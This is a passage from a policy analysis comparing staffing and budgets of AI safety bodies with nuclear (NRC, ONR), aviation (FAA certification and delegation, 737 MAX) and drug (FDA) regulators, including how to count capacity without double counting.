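| National Cyber Shield, without the challenge fund | Outer | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| NERV Centre | Outer | 23 | 50% | 12 |

The narrow count is £106 million a year, the middle count £116 million and the broad count about £155 million. The broad count would fall to about £123 million if the October money has to last five years, and rise to £206 million if the four outer-ring lines in the table were counted at full value. The number of AI staff at regulators is a guess, but tripling it would add only £20 million.

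The broad figure is still likely to be too low because it includes only new money for defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its health agencies had staff before October, some of whom presumably work on AI-enabled threats. The broad figure should not be quoted as a national total until these agencies' existing budgets have been assessed in the same way.

The table also excludes the challenge fund, because it goes to companies for innovation outside government, and the support that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity lab, because it is not public spending.

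### Checking for double counting

A reader of the October announcement could easily count some money twice by adding the biosecurity total to its two parts, and the cyber shield to its challenge fund. This would give £605 million instead of £415 million. The mistake would be hard to spot because, as EconoTimes notes, Reuters and Sky News put the broader AI package at about £600 million. That package also includes chip design, investment in British AI firms and other items unrelated to security. Its listed items add up to £621 million, a total the government did not give.

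Joint projects create a subtler risk of double counting. In November 2024 the British government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research with an initial £8 million (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). Its partners included UK AISI, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the intelligence agency GCHQ and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. A researcher who asked each partner what it spends on AI security could count the same project four times. The defence laboratory is also part of the new biosecurity initiative, along with the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. If some of the £65 million ends up in their budgets, adding those budgets later would count it again.

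The safest practice is to record money where an organisation finally spends it, leaving it out of the funder's total, and to count staff where they work, noting who pays them. Neither rule helps if the records do not name the projects, and then it is better to publish a range than to assume the overlap is zero.

### The same rule for nuclear power

American nuclear oversight is also dispersed, so a fair comparison has to apply the same rule to it. NRC staff who review and inspect reactors belong in the inner ring because they assess the most hazardous technology directly. The middle ring covers people who regulate radioactive material in hospitals, factories and laboratories. Some of them work for the NRC, but many work for state governments that have taken over this job by agreement with the NRC. The outer ring includes Energy Department teams that respond to radiological emergencies, customs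 officers who screen cargo for radioactive material, and Federal Emergency Management Agency officials who evaluate plans for evacuating the area around a plant.

Sorted this way, the NRC's total headcount is too large for a narrow count, because it includes people who license medical and industrial uses, and too small for a broad one. In aviation, the narrow count should include the National Transportation Safety Board's investigators as well as the relevant FAA staff.

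Comparing a broad count for one field with a narrow count for another can distort the result considerably. On the assumptions above, Britain's broad AI count is almost one and a half times its narrow count. Comparing that broad count with a nuclear regulator's reactor staff alone would make the gap look about a third smaller than it would if both counts were narrow. Comparing UK AISI alone with everyone in government who deals with radiation would exaggerate the gap, perhaps by more, since nuclear oversight has had decades to spread across other agencies.

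## Nuclear regulators: staff per reactor

The quickest nuclear benchmark to calculate is the NRC's staff per American power reactor. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, published in April 2026, lists 2,802 full-time-equivalent staff, a budget of $971.5 million and 95 operating reactors for fiscal 2026, or 29.5 full-time-equivalent staff and $10.2 million per reactor. Both ratios are too high for most comparisons with AI bodies because more than a third of the staff work on something other than the existing power reactors.

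A count of 94 reactors, which excludes Palisades in Michigan, is also defensible. Palisades regained its operating status in August 2025, but in mid-2026 its owner still had work to finish before it could load fuel, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The plant still belongs in a staffing ratio because the NRC was inspecting it.

### Correcting the ratio

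The NRC divides its budget into "business lines", one of which is operating reactors. An appendix allocates corporate support, such as computing, personnel and finance, among the lines. The unrelated work and its support staff can therefore be removed one step at a time.

| Staff counted, fiscal 2026 budget | FTE | FTE per reactor | $ million per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 2,802 | 29.5 | 10.2 |
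| Without the inspector general, who audits the NRC | 2,734 | 28.8 | 10.0 |
| Also without materials and waste | 2,149 | 22.6 | 7.8 |
| Also without new reactors | 1,747 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| Also without corporate support | 1,380 | 14.5 | 4.3 |

The figure of 18.4 staff per reactor is comparable with an AI body's total staff, because both include administrative employees such as payroll staff. A comparison with technical staff, such as the 100 or more at UK AISI, should exclude those employees and the 314 supervisors and mission-support staff in the operating reactors line, which leaves about 11 per reactor. The line also covers 29 research reactors and similar facilities, but only about 30 people work on them.

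These are budgeted positions, and the NRC has not filled them all. In its status report, the NRC expected to use 2,453 FTE in fiscal 2026, an eighth less than its budget allowed. If the shortage fell evenly on all its work, the corrected ratio would be about 16. The shortage may have been uneven, but the figures for individual offices do not show whether it was, because a reorganisation in June moved many people between them.

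Even within nuclear power, the staffing ratio depends on the unit chosen. The 95 reactors are on 55 sites, so the same 1,747 people come to about 18 per reactor or 32 per site.

### What the staff do

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, or at least 110 across the 55 sites. They work there every day, watch operations and respond first when something goes wrong. Specialists visit from regional offices to examine subjects such as engineering and radiation protection. Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffed in 2025, according to the NRC's review of its oversight programme that year.

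Inspection accounts for a small part of the NRC's staff per reactor. NRC staff spent 279,469 hours on inspection-related work at operating reactors in 2025. Assuming one person can do 1,500 hours of such work in a year, this took about 186 people, or about two per reactor. The remaining 16 or so budgeted staff per reactor include those who review applications, do research, write rules, prepare for emergencies, and train or manage other staff.

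Much of the review work is on licence amendments. A company needs the NRC's approval to change the terms of its licence, for instance to run a reactor at higher power. The budget forecasts 562 amendments and exemptions for fiscal 2026, about six per reactor. Open amendment requests rose from 192 at the end of September 2025 to 310 nine months later. A 43-day government shutdown accounts for some of the increase, but companies also filed more requests than usual in early 2026.

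The NRC gives every plant a minimum programme of "baseline" inspections. Companies report performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC grades these, along with its inspectors' findings, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. Poor grades move a reactor into a worse column of a table called the Action Matrix, which sets how much extra inspection it gets. For 2025, the NRC put 90 reactors in the best column and five in the next, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

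In the first half of 2026, reactors in the NRC's second performance column received an average of 676 hours of direct inspection, only 6 percent more than the 637 hours for reactors in the best column. No reactor was in the third or fourth column. The current average therefore includes almost no work on seriously troubled plants, although the NRC must have staff it could send to one. An AI body with only enough staff for an ordinary month would lack that reserve if a dangerous model appeared.

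### Who pays

The companies that the NRC regulates pay for most of its budget. Congress requires the agency to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, apart from certain excluded activities such as preparing rules for advanced reactors. In the fiscal 2026 budget, fees cover $819 million, or 84 percent.

The NRC charges companies service fees for work on their own applications and inspections, and annual fees for shared work such as research and rulemaking. For fiscal 2026, it proposed to collect $189.4 million from service fees and $630.3 million from annual fees, according to Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). The final hourly rate for services is $337, reduced to $154 for qualifying advanced reactor applicants, according to Electric Energy Online (2026).

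According to the budget document, the annual fee for 2026 is about $5.6 million per reactor. By law, this fee should not exceed its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which is about $6.7 million. The annual fees from two reactors would exceed the $10 million that Congress appropriated for CAISI. Congress still sets the NRC's budget, so the fees do not let the NRC hire as it likes.

### Cuts since 2024

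The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to make licensing and inspection more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which went further by calling for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, deadlines for licensing decisions, caps on review fees and less burdensome inspections. The NRC's staff has since shrunk faster than its budget.

| Fiscal year | Budgeted FTE, whole agency | FTE used | Budgeted FTE per reactor, operating reactors only |
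|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,921 | 2,809 | 19.9 |
| 2026 | 2,802 | 2,453 (projected) | 18.4 |
| 2027 (request) | 2,606 | Not yet known | 17.1 |

In fiscal 2025, 335 people left the NRC and 105 joined. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, another 357 left and 72 joined. Some left through a government-wide resignation programme, but the NRC also blames competition from private employers. It recruits well at entry level and trains people for years, but then struggles to keep them when they are most valuable to other employers.

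The NRC also now aims to finish reviewing most licence amendments within 12 months, compared with its previous general limit of 24. Since October 2026, it has capped service fees for many reviews, so applicants know the most they will pay.

The cuts to inspection are larger. In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that the NRC (2026) expected to reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, from about 2,012 to about 1,250 a year at a typical site with two reactors. For example, a 175-hour engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year, reducing its average to about 58 hours a year. The staff also proposed halving security inspection hours, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). By 2028 the NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants and will watch the companies run their own, according to Nuclear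 News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

These changes would barely affect the number of staff per reactor. Removing 765 hours at each of 55 sites would save about 28 people's work, again assuming 1,500 hours per person, or 0.3 people per reactor. The ratio would fall only from 18.4 to 18.1, even though inspectors would spend over a third less time on baseline inspection.

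### Is the NRC too large?

The nuclear industry has complained for years that the NRC inspects too much. At one point it argued that baseline inspection hours had risen by about 30 percent since 1999 and asked for a cut of at least 20 percent, according to Power Magazine. But in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the NRC's executive director for operations puts the requirement at 2,165 hours per site in 2000 and 2,012 now, a fall of 7 percent (King, 2026). The two accounts probably differ partly because the NRC's staff used the hours its inspection procedures call for, while the industry was looking at the hours inspectors actually spent.

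King argues for the cuts on the grounds that plants have improved much faster than inspection has declined. Events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2024. Sudden reactor shutdowns per year have roughly halved since the early 2000s, despite a recent rise, and findings graded worse than green have fallen by about 70 percent. Some reactors closed over this period, but King reports much the same trends per reactor.

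In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell approved most of the changes but called King's history of inspection hours somewhat misleading. Hours rose to nearly 2,400 per site between 2007 and 2012 before coming down, so inspectors had been unusually busy during part of the period in which plants improved. Crowell also objected to a plan to drop the team inspection that checks whether a company finds and fixes its own problems. King's staff had noted that the inspection had produced no findings worse than green in ten years. Crowell answered that its purpose is to catch a weakness before it becomes serious. The commissioners kept a smaller version of the inspection, to be done every three years.

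Both sides can use the same safety record because it doesn't show why plants improved. If they improved because they replaced equipment and maintained it better, the NRC can inspect less with little loss of safety. But if repeated inspections were part of the reason, the cuts could slowly undo the gains. King concedes that the trends cannot show how many inspection hours a plant needs. They make some reduction reasonable, but the figure of 38 percent is a guess about how much the NRC can cut.

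The next few years should provide better evidence if analysts choose the right measure. The NRC has raised the threshold for recording minor problems, so the number of findings will fall even if plants stay the same. Findings had already dropped from 489 in 2024 to 299 in 2025, when the NRC reduced its inspection samples and the government shutdown left some inspections undone. Sudden reactor shutdowns and near-accidents are more reliable measures because they depend less on how closely inspectors look.

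The critics have a good recent example on speed. The NRC expected to charge $9.35 million for reviewing the construction permit for a small reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority wants to build at Clinch River. It had billed $2.8 million for work up to March 2026 and finished the final safety evaluation in June 2026. Some bills were still to come, but the review seems to have needed much less labour than the NRC had planned. It will take far longer to find out whether the reviewers missed anything.

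Crowell is more worried that new plants will draw regulators' attention away from old ones. Investigators named such a shift as an underlying cause of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The budget gives his worry some support, since direct staff for operating reactors fall from 1,498 in the fiscal 2025 budget to 1,276 in the 2027 request, while those for new reactors rise from 294 to 306. Crowell adds that experienced inspectors are hard to replace with staff from elsewhere in the agency. If he is right, the departures have reduced the NRC's capacity by more than the headcount suggests.

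### Britain's regulator

The raw ratio of staff to reactors can be badly misleading, as in the case of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The ONR has very roughly 700 staff, though the latest figure in its annual report is the better one to quote. Britain has nine operating power reactors, so the raw ratio is nearly 80 staff per reactor, well over twice the American ratio.

Much of the ONR's work is on sites other than those nine reactors, including the Sellafield waste and reprocessing site, old reactors being dismantled, new ones under construction at Hinkley Point, and some defence sites. To match the corrected American figure of 18.4 staff per reactor, the ONR would need about 165 people working on operating reactors, less than a quarter of its staff. Without a breakdown of ONR staff by type of work, the British figure cannot show whether Britain oversees each reactor more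 closely than the United States does. A small fleet probably raises the ratio somewhat, because a regulator needs experts in subjects such as earthquakes and reactor physics however few reactors it oversees.

### What is AI's counterpart to a reactor?

A reactor is the potential source of harm, the unit the NRC licenses and a fixed site that inspectors can visit. One company is responsible for its safety. In AI, these roles are split. The model has the dangerous abilities, the data centre is the physical site, the developer is the company, and much of the harm would occur in deployments, where people use the model.

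The developer is the easiest unit to count. If there are five frontier developers, the NRC's ratio of 18.4 staff per reactor gives 92 people, and UK AISI already has more technical staff than that. But this treats a whole company as one reactor. About 20 companies operate the American reactors, so the NRC has nearly 90 people per company. At that ratio, a regulator of five developers would need about 440 people.

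A data centre resembles a plant site, and inspectors could visit one to check whether thieves could steal a model. But the data centre is a poor unit for most other purposes, because a model can run in many data centres, each of which can also run other models.

Models seem the most natural equivalent of reactors, but developers replace their best models within months, whereas the NRC is renewing licences for reactors that have run for decades. Most of the work of overseeing a model therefore comes around its release, so the NRC's reviews of new reactors are a better guide than its supervision of old ones. For fiscal 2027 the agency wants 49 staff for seven construction permit reviews, or seven per review, not counting supervisors and corporate support.

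AI deployments are more like hospitals that use radioactive material than like reactors. The NRC budgets 253 people, including corporate support, for users of such material. It directly oversees roughly 2,000 licences, or about one person for every eight licences. At the reactor ratio of about 18 people each, 10,000 AI deployments would take 184,000 staff, so that ratio is wrong for them.

The table applies each nuclear ratio to an assumed number of AI units. Those numbers are round figures for illustration.

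| AI unit | Closest nuclear unit | NRC staff per unit | Assumed AI units | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Operating company | 87 | 5 | 440 |
| Data centre | Plant site | 32 | 30 | 950 |
| Model in use | Operating reactor | 18 | 25 | 460 |
| Model before release | Construction permit review | 7 | 25 a year | 175 |
| Deployment | User of radioactive material | 0.13 | 10,000 | 1,300 |

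The right row for comparison depends on what the AI body does. CAISSI and UK AISI mainly test models, so the fourth row, with 175 people, suits them best. That is more than five times the 33 people CAISSI's budget might pay for, while UK AISI could come close to 175. The EU AI Office supervises companies and has 71 people in its enforcement units, compared with 440 in the first row. A regulator that both approved models and supervised their use would need staff from more than one row, as the NRC does.

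This comparison assumes that an AI unit takes as much work as its nuclear counterpart, which nobody has shown. The NRC takes a year or more to review a construction permit application, while the voluntary US framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model. Doing a year's work by seven people in 30 days would take about 85 people, all working on the same model.

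## Aviation regulators: certification staff and delegation to manufacturers

The closest match to an AI testing body in aviation is the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which decides whether aircraft designs are safe and whether factories build them correctly. The comparison has to leave out most of the FAA. Two-thirds of its $13.7 billion operations budget pays for air traffic control, a service to pilots rather than oversight of a hazardous product. Many of its safety staff belong to Flight Standards, which oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics.

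The service has about 1,500 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, according to an undated FAA job advertisement that was online in July 2024. Its fiscal 2026 budget is $379.2 million, according to a letter to Congress from the Aerospace Industries Association (2026), a trade group. The table shows these figures alongside those in the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*.

| What the count includes | Staff | Budget, fiscal 2026 | Staff relative to the service | Budget relative to the service |
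|---|---|---|---|---|
| All FAA operations | 39,645 FTE | $13.7 billion | 26 times | 36 times |
| Aviation safety, including Flight Standards | 7,482 FTE | $1.8 billion | 5 times | 5 times |
| Aircraft Certification Service | About 1,500 people | $379 million | 1 | 1 |

The headcount is at least two years old but probably still about right. Aviation safety as a whole costs about $241,000 per employee, and at that rate $379.2 million would pay for roughly 1,580 people.

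Comparing CAISSI with the whole FAA, rather than with its certification service, would greatly exaggerate the gap in capacity. CAISSI's budget might pay for 33 people. The certification service has about 45 times that many staff, and all FAA operations have about 1,200 times as many. The exaggeration would be greater for budgets, because the FAA's full budget of $22.6 billion, which also covers airport grants and new equipment, is about 60 times that of the certification service.

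At the end of fiscal 2025, the FAA had 57 non-supervisory inspectors for the manufacture of large transport aircraft and 194 for other manufacturing, according to its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. Those 57 are the right comparison for inspectors who would visit a handful of very large AI companies, because even the service's total is too broad for that purpose.

### How the FAA approves an aircraft

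Type certification is the approval of a design. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA decides which safety rules the design must meet. It writes special conditions for any feature that the rules did not foresee.
2. The two sides agree on a plan. For each rule, the plan gives the test or analysis that the manufacturer will use and names who will judge the result.
3. The manufacturer's engineers do this work and submit the evidence. In the FAA's vocabulary, they "show" compliance.
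4. Someone acting for the government reviews the evidence and "finds" that the design complies. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft.
5. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design.
6. The FAA separately approves the factory's production system. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

If a fault appears later, the FAA can order every owner to fix it.

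Certifying a new version of an existing aircraft is a shorter process, in which the FAA mainly examines the changes, but it can still take years. Boeing's 737 MAX 10 first flew in June 2021, and the company and the FAA did not hold their final certification meeting until October 2026, according to Ostrower in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*.

### Who acts for the government

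The person who finds compliance in the fourth step often works for the manufacturer. Under delegation, which American law has long allowed, a regulator authorises a company's own employees to make such findings on the regulator's behalf. The FAA used to rely mainly on individual designees, chosen one by one. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which dates from 2005, it authorises a whole company, which sets up a unit of employees to do the work. The company pays these unit members, and many also have ordinary engineering jobs there.

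Unit members can approve test plans, find that a part or system meets a rule, and issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. Their authority depends on a procedures manual that the FAA has accepted. The FAA still issues the type certificate, chooses which rules apply and sets any special conditions. It can also take back any finding it has delegated.

At first the company largely chose the unit members itself. The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2011) warned that a company could appoint people with poor qualifications or a bad record. Only three of the five FAA offices it visited had checked candidates' past performance in an FAA database.

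Delegation is now routine. At the end of 2025, the certification service oversaw 63 authorised organisations and 1,889 designees. By commonly quoted figures for about 2020, Boeing's unit had around 1,500 members and the FAA office that oversaw it had around 40 people, or one for every 38 members. If each of the 40 spent 1,500 hours a year on oversight, each unit member would get 40 hours a year. The true figure was lower because the office also did its own certification work. The FAA has since changed how it oversees Boeing, so the ratio may have changed.

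### Visible and effective capacity

An agency's visible capacity is its own staff. Its effective capacity also includes the work that delegated staff do for it:

effective capacity = agency staff + (delegated staff × share of their time spent on the agency's findings)

The share of time is unknown, so the table uses several values. The second column covers the FAA's Boeing office and Boeing's unit. The third covers the whole certification service, its 1,889 designees and Boeing's unit, assuming the FAA's count of designees excludes unit members.

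| Share of time spent on FAA findings | Boeing only | Certification service |
|---|---|---|
| None (visible capacity) | 40 | 1,500 |
| 25% | 420 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 790 | 3,200 |
| 100% | 1,540 | 4,900 |

The third column leaves out the units at the other 62 organisations, so its totals are too low in every row except the first. It also mixes figures from about 2020 to 2025. Still, delegation probably increases the service's labour by at least half, and at Boeing it may multiply the FAA's labour by ten or more. A comparison based only on FAA employees would understate how many people check aircraft designs.

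The formula counts an hour of a Boeing employee's time the same as an hour of an FAA engineer's. The certification of the 737 MAX is the best-known reason to doubt that the two are equivalent.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX was an updated version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in the 1960s, so Boeing used the shorter certification route. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. During development, Boeing let MCAS move that part much further and act at lower speeds, but each activation still depended on a single sensor. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

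By the time the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing's unit, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance was also poorly suited to new technology in existing models, and the agency had no system for focusing its oversight of Boeing's unit on the greatest risks.

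Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the established certification process, according to Bloomberg News, which saw an inspector general's report before its release. This makes it hard to blame delegation alone. FAA engineers who assessed MCAS themselves might have made the same mistake if Boeing had given them the same incomplete information. But they would have had more reason to ask what had changed, and they would not have worked for a company with a delivery schedule to meet.

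A smaller failure on the same aircraft bears more directly on delegated staff. Boeing delivered MAX aircraft with a broken warning light that was meant to show when two sensors disagreed. FAA rules did not require the light, but it was part of the approved design, so every aircraft had to have a working one. Two members of Congress, DeFazio and Larsen, wrote in a letter that the FAA took no action against the unit members involved.

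A regulator that does the work itself may still not be independent of the manufacturer. The FAA ran its own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure when it was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### The 2020 reform

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It requires manufacturers of large aircraft to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including changes to systems like MCAS. It also limits delegation of findings on new critical features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA can now approve or reject individual unit members, who can speak to FAA staff directly. The law forbids managers to interfere with unit members' work for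 the FAA.

The FAA was slow to implement the provisions on unit members, writing them into its ODA procedures only in fiscal 2025. It also set up a team to review allegations of interference, according to its *Aviation Safety Workforce Plan*.

The law also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel held more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations in a report published by the FAA. Some interviewees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. If they are right, the legal protection is weaker in practice than the text of the law suggests, because engineers who expect punishment may keep quiet.

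### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a newly delivered 737 MAX 9 in flight. All 177 people on board survived, according to the NZ Herald. Boeing had sent the aircraft out without the bolts that hold the panel in place, so the fault was in production, not design.

The accident is a poor example of failed delegation, although it is often described as a second case of it. The FAA had taken over the final approval of every new MAX in 2019, so its own inspectors, not Boeing's, would have cleared this one. Their check came at the end of production, when the missing bolts were out of sight. Someone would have had to notice earlier that workers had opened the panel without leaving a proper record.

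The FAA's wider oversight of the factory was weak too. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that these processes were not effective. From 2021 to 2023, the FAA carried out more than its required minimum of audits at 737 and 787 plants and suppliers (Anchorage Daily News, 2024). The problems persisted, so the number of audits was a poor measure of how well the FAA was overseeing Boeing. The inspector general also criticised how the FAA handled allegations that Boeing had put undue pressure on unit members.

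After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories and audited products more often. For fiscal 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-47* recommended $9.7 million more for overseeing airlines and production, with priority for Boeing. The FAA's 2027 budget request includes 24 new certification posts, partly to increase its presence at Boeing and other manufacturers. Yet the agency's staffing model forecasts 53 inspectors for large transport manufacturing in 2027, four fewer than in 2025.

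Boeing has since regained some authority. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, because the two had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*).

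The weekly turns were a good test because both groups judged similar aircraft from the same factories. They showed that Boeing's inspectors could be about as strict as the FAA's while the FAA was watching, but not what Boeing would do under less scrutiny or whether both groups missed the same faults. The test also covered only the last check on finished aircraft, whereas the mistakes with MCAS came much earlier, when the design was approved.

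### Is delegation worth it?

The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and a regulator could hardly hire enough people with the same knowledge. In fiscal 2025 the FAA hired 60 safety engineers and lost 91, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. If Boeing's 1,500 unit members spend a quarter of their time on FAA findings, the FAA would need 375 more people to do that work. At $241,000 each, they would cost about $90 million a year, nearly a quarter of the certification service's budget.

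Delegation can also save time, because a company does not have to wait for a government engineer to review a routine part. Industry has made this argument for years. In 2012, a joint government and industry report recommended that the FAA expand its use of ODA, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015).

The conflict of interest is just as clear, because a unit member who rejects a design may delay a product their employer depends on. In a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees, whose results the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained, only 47 percent agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The survey was not limited to unit members, but they work in the same company.

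Loss of skill inside the agency may be the more serious problem in the long run. Engineers who only read other people's assessments get less practice at making their own, and the best ones may leave for more interesting work. The agency then has less expertise and must delegate more. The FAA has recently lost engineers. This doesn't prove that delegation is weakening the agency's skills, since engineers may also leave because private employers pay well, but it makes any such decline harder to reverse.

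On balance, the record supports delegating routine findings while the agency keeps anything new or critical, which is roughly what the 2020 law requires. But someone must first recognise which features are critical, and the FAA did not recognise that MCAS was.

### When company staff count as public capacity

The aviation cases suggest five conditions for counting a company's employees as part of a regulator's capacity. AI developers already test their own models for dangerous abilities before release, so the table applies the same conditions to them.

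| Condition | Aircraft manufacturers since 2020 | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A public body sets the standard and decides what to delegate | Yes | Partly in the EU; mostly no in Britain and the United States |
| It can reject or remove the people who make the findings | Yes | No |
| Those people can report to it without fear | Yes in law, but some doubt it in practice | Some legal protection for whistleblowers, but no role as a regulator's delegates |
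| The company must disclose changes that affect safety | Yes | The EU AI Office can demand documents; elsewhere disclosure is largely voluntary |
| The public body can repeat some of the work and take it back | Yes, though the FAA is short of engineers | UK AISI can repeat tests on models that companies share |

AI developers fail the second condition everywhere, and in Britain and the United States they also fail most of the others. Their testers are like the Boeing engineers who show compliance in the third step of type certification, but no one at an AI developer has the separate job of finding compliance for the government. Even excellent work by these testers is the applicant's evidence rather than the regulator's judgement, so for now they add nothing to public capacity. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies differ because the developer does not employ them.

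Counting developers' own staff would greatly change the totals. Suppose five developers each had 100 people testing models for dangerous abilities. Adding those 500 to the 33 people that CAISSI might afford would make American capacity look 16 times as large, although no public body would have gained any control over the tests.

A law could turn some of these testers into delegates. If all 500 met the five conditions and spent half their time on findings for a regulator, they would add the equivalent of 250 full-time staff. The regulator would need 13 people to oversee them at Boeing's old ratio of one overseer to 38 unit members, but overseers working at that ratio failed to catch the problem with MCAS. At one to ten, it would need 50, more than CAISSI could pay for with its entire 2026 budget.

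## Drug regulators: reviewers per application

An AI model awaiting release is more like an application to sell a new medicine than like an operating reactor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a deadline for reviewing each application and records the hours its staff spend on it. Its drug centre has 5,813 full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) and $2.23 billion for fiscal 2026, according to FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026*. Fees from drug companies supply 78 percent of the money.

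Those totals include work on generic drugs but leave out vaccines and gene therapies, which a separate biologics centre reviews. The FDA's programme for reviewing new prescription drugs is a better starting point because it draws on both centres. According to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, the programme used 5,153 FTE and $1.76 billion in fiscal 2025, and 77 percent of the money came from fees.

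Companies filed 157 original applications that year, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. About 75 were for novel products, meaning new active ingredients or biological products, and most of the rest were for new versions of known drugs. Of the 129 applications from fiscal 2024, FDA approved roughly 90 in the first round of review.

Dividing staff by applications gives 33 FTE per application, but this is about nine times the labour that a review actually takes.

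### Reviewers, inspectors and everyone else

The performance report breaks the programme's staff down by office.

| Group | FTE, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Office of New Drugs, which leads the medical review | 1,313 |
| Statistics and clinical pharmacology | 597 |
| Manufacturing quality | 443 |
| Safety surveillance | 268 |
| Review offices of the biologics centre | 678 |
| Field inspectors | 128 |
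| Policy, compliance, management, computing and other support | About 1,730 |

The first five rows add up to about 3,300 people, or 64 percent of the total. They are the closest match for the technical staff of an AI testing body, although they include some managers and administrators. Inspectors make up a small share because the FDA pays for most drug inspection outside this programme. Its 2026 plan has 1,063 FTE in the whole field force for human drugs, including staff time spent inspecting factories that make generics and older medicines.

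### How a review works

The company starts producing evidence years before it applies. It tests the compound in animals, notifies the FDA before trying it in people, and then usually runs three phases of trials. It uses the early trials to look for a safe dose and the last ones to compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in many patients. Companies can ask the FDA to agree to a trial's design in advance, and they made 133 such requests in fiscal 2025.

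The application contains the results of the trials and animal studies, a description of how the company makes the drug, and a proposed label. Physicians weigh the benefits against the risks, and statisticians check the company's analysis of the trials. Toxicologists read the animal studies, pharmacologists examine the dose, and chemists assess the manufacturing. Inspectors may visit the factory before the FDA decides.

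For a novel drug, the FDA first takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It then aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug, and has promised to meet each of these goals 90 percent of the time. If the company submits major new data, the FDA can extend the review once, by three months. If the FDA turns the application down, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can resubmit.

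On difficult applications, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and often vote. The FDA does not have to follow their advice.

Trials can miss rare side effects, so the FDA continues to monitor a drug after approval. It can require further studies or stronger warnings, and a drug may leave the market if its risks are found to be too great. The FDA's monitoring tools include Sentinel, a network of health records and insurance claims that analysts can search for signs of harm.

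### Hours per application

The FDA publishes the average staff time per review, based on three years of timesheets. The table converts those hours to people, again assuming one person can do 1,500 hours of this work in a year.

| | Novel products | Other new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per application | 7,849 | 2,922 |
| People working for a year, per application | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Applications filed in fiscal 2025 | 75 | 82 |
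| People needed for all of them | 392 | 160 |

Reviewing a year's original applications therefore takes about 550 people, or 11 percent of the programme's staff. The rest review other submissions, advise companies during development, write guidance and monitor safety. In fiscal 2025 companies also filed about 280 requests to add new uses or make similar changes to approved drugs, and about 3,450 manufacturing changes.

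### What the companies pay

A company pays a fee when it submits an application, whatever the FDA later decides. The full fee was about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025, judging by the total collected and the number of payers. Companies also pay about $400,000 a year for each eligible product on the market. These annual fees are meant to raise 80 percent of the revenue, so the FDA's income does not depend heavily on how many applications arrive in a given year. Exemptions are common, especially for small companies and rare-disease drugs.

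The law prevents Congress from simply replacing taxpayers' money with fees, because the FDA can spend the fees only if it also spends at least as much of its ordinary appropriation on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. Even so, the FDA as a whole has come to rely more on industry fees. From fiscal 2021 to 2026, its fee revenue rose by more than 30 percent and its appropriations by about 2 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

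### More reviewers and faster approvals

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for reviewing applications. The fees brought in $329 million in the first five years and $5.3 billion from 2018 to 2022, without adjusting for inflation.

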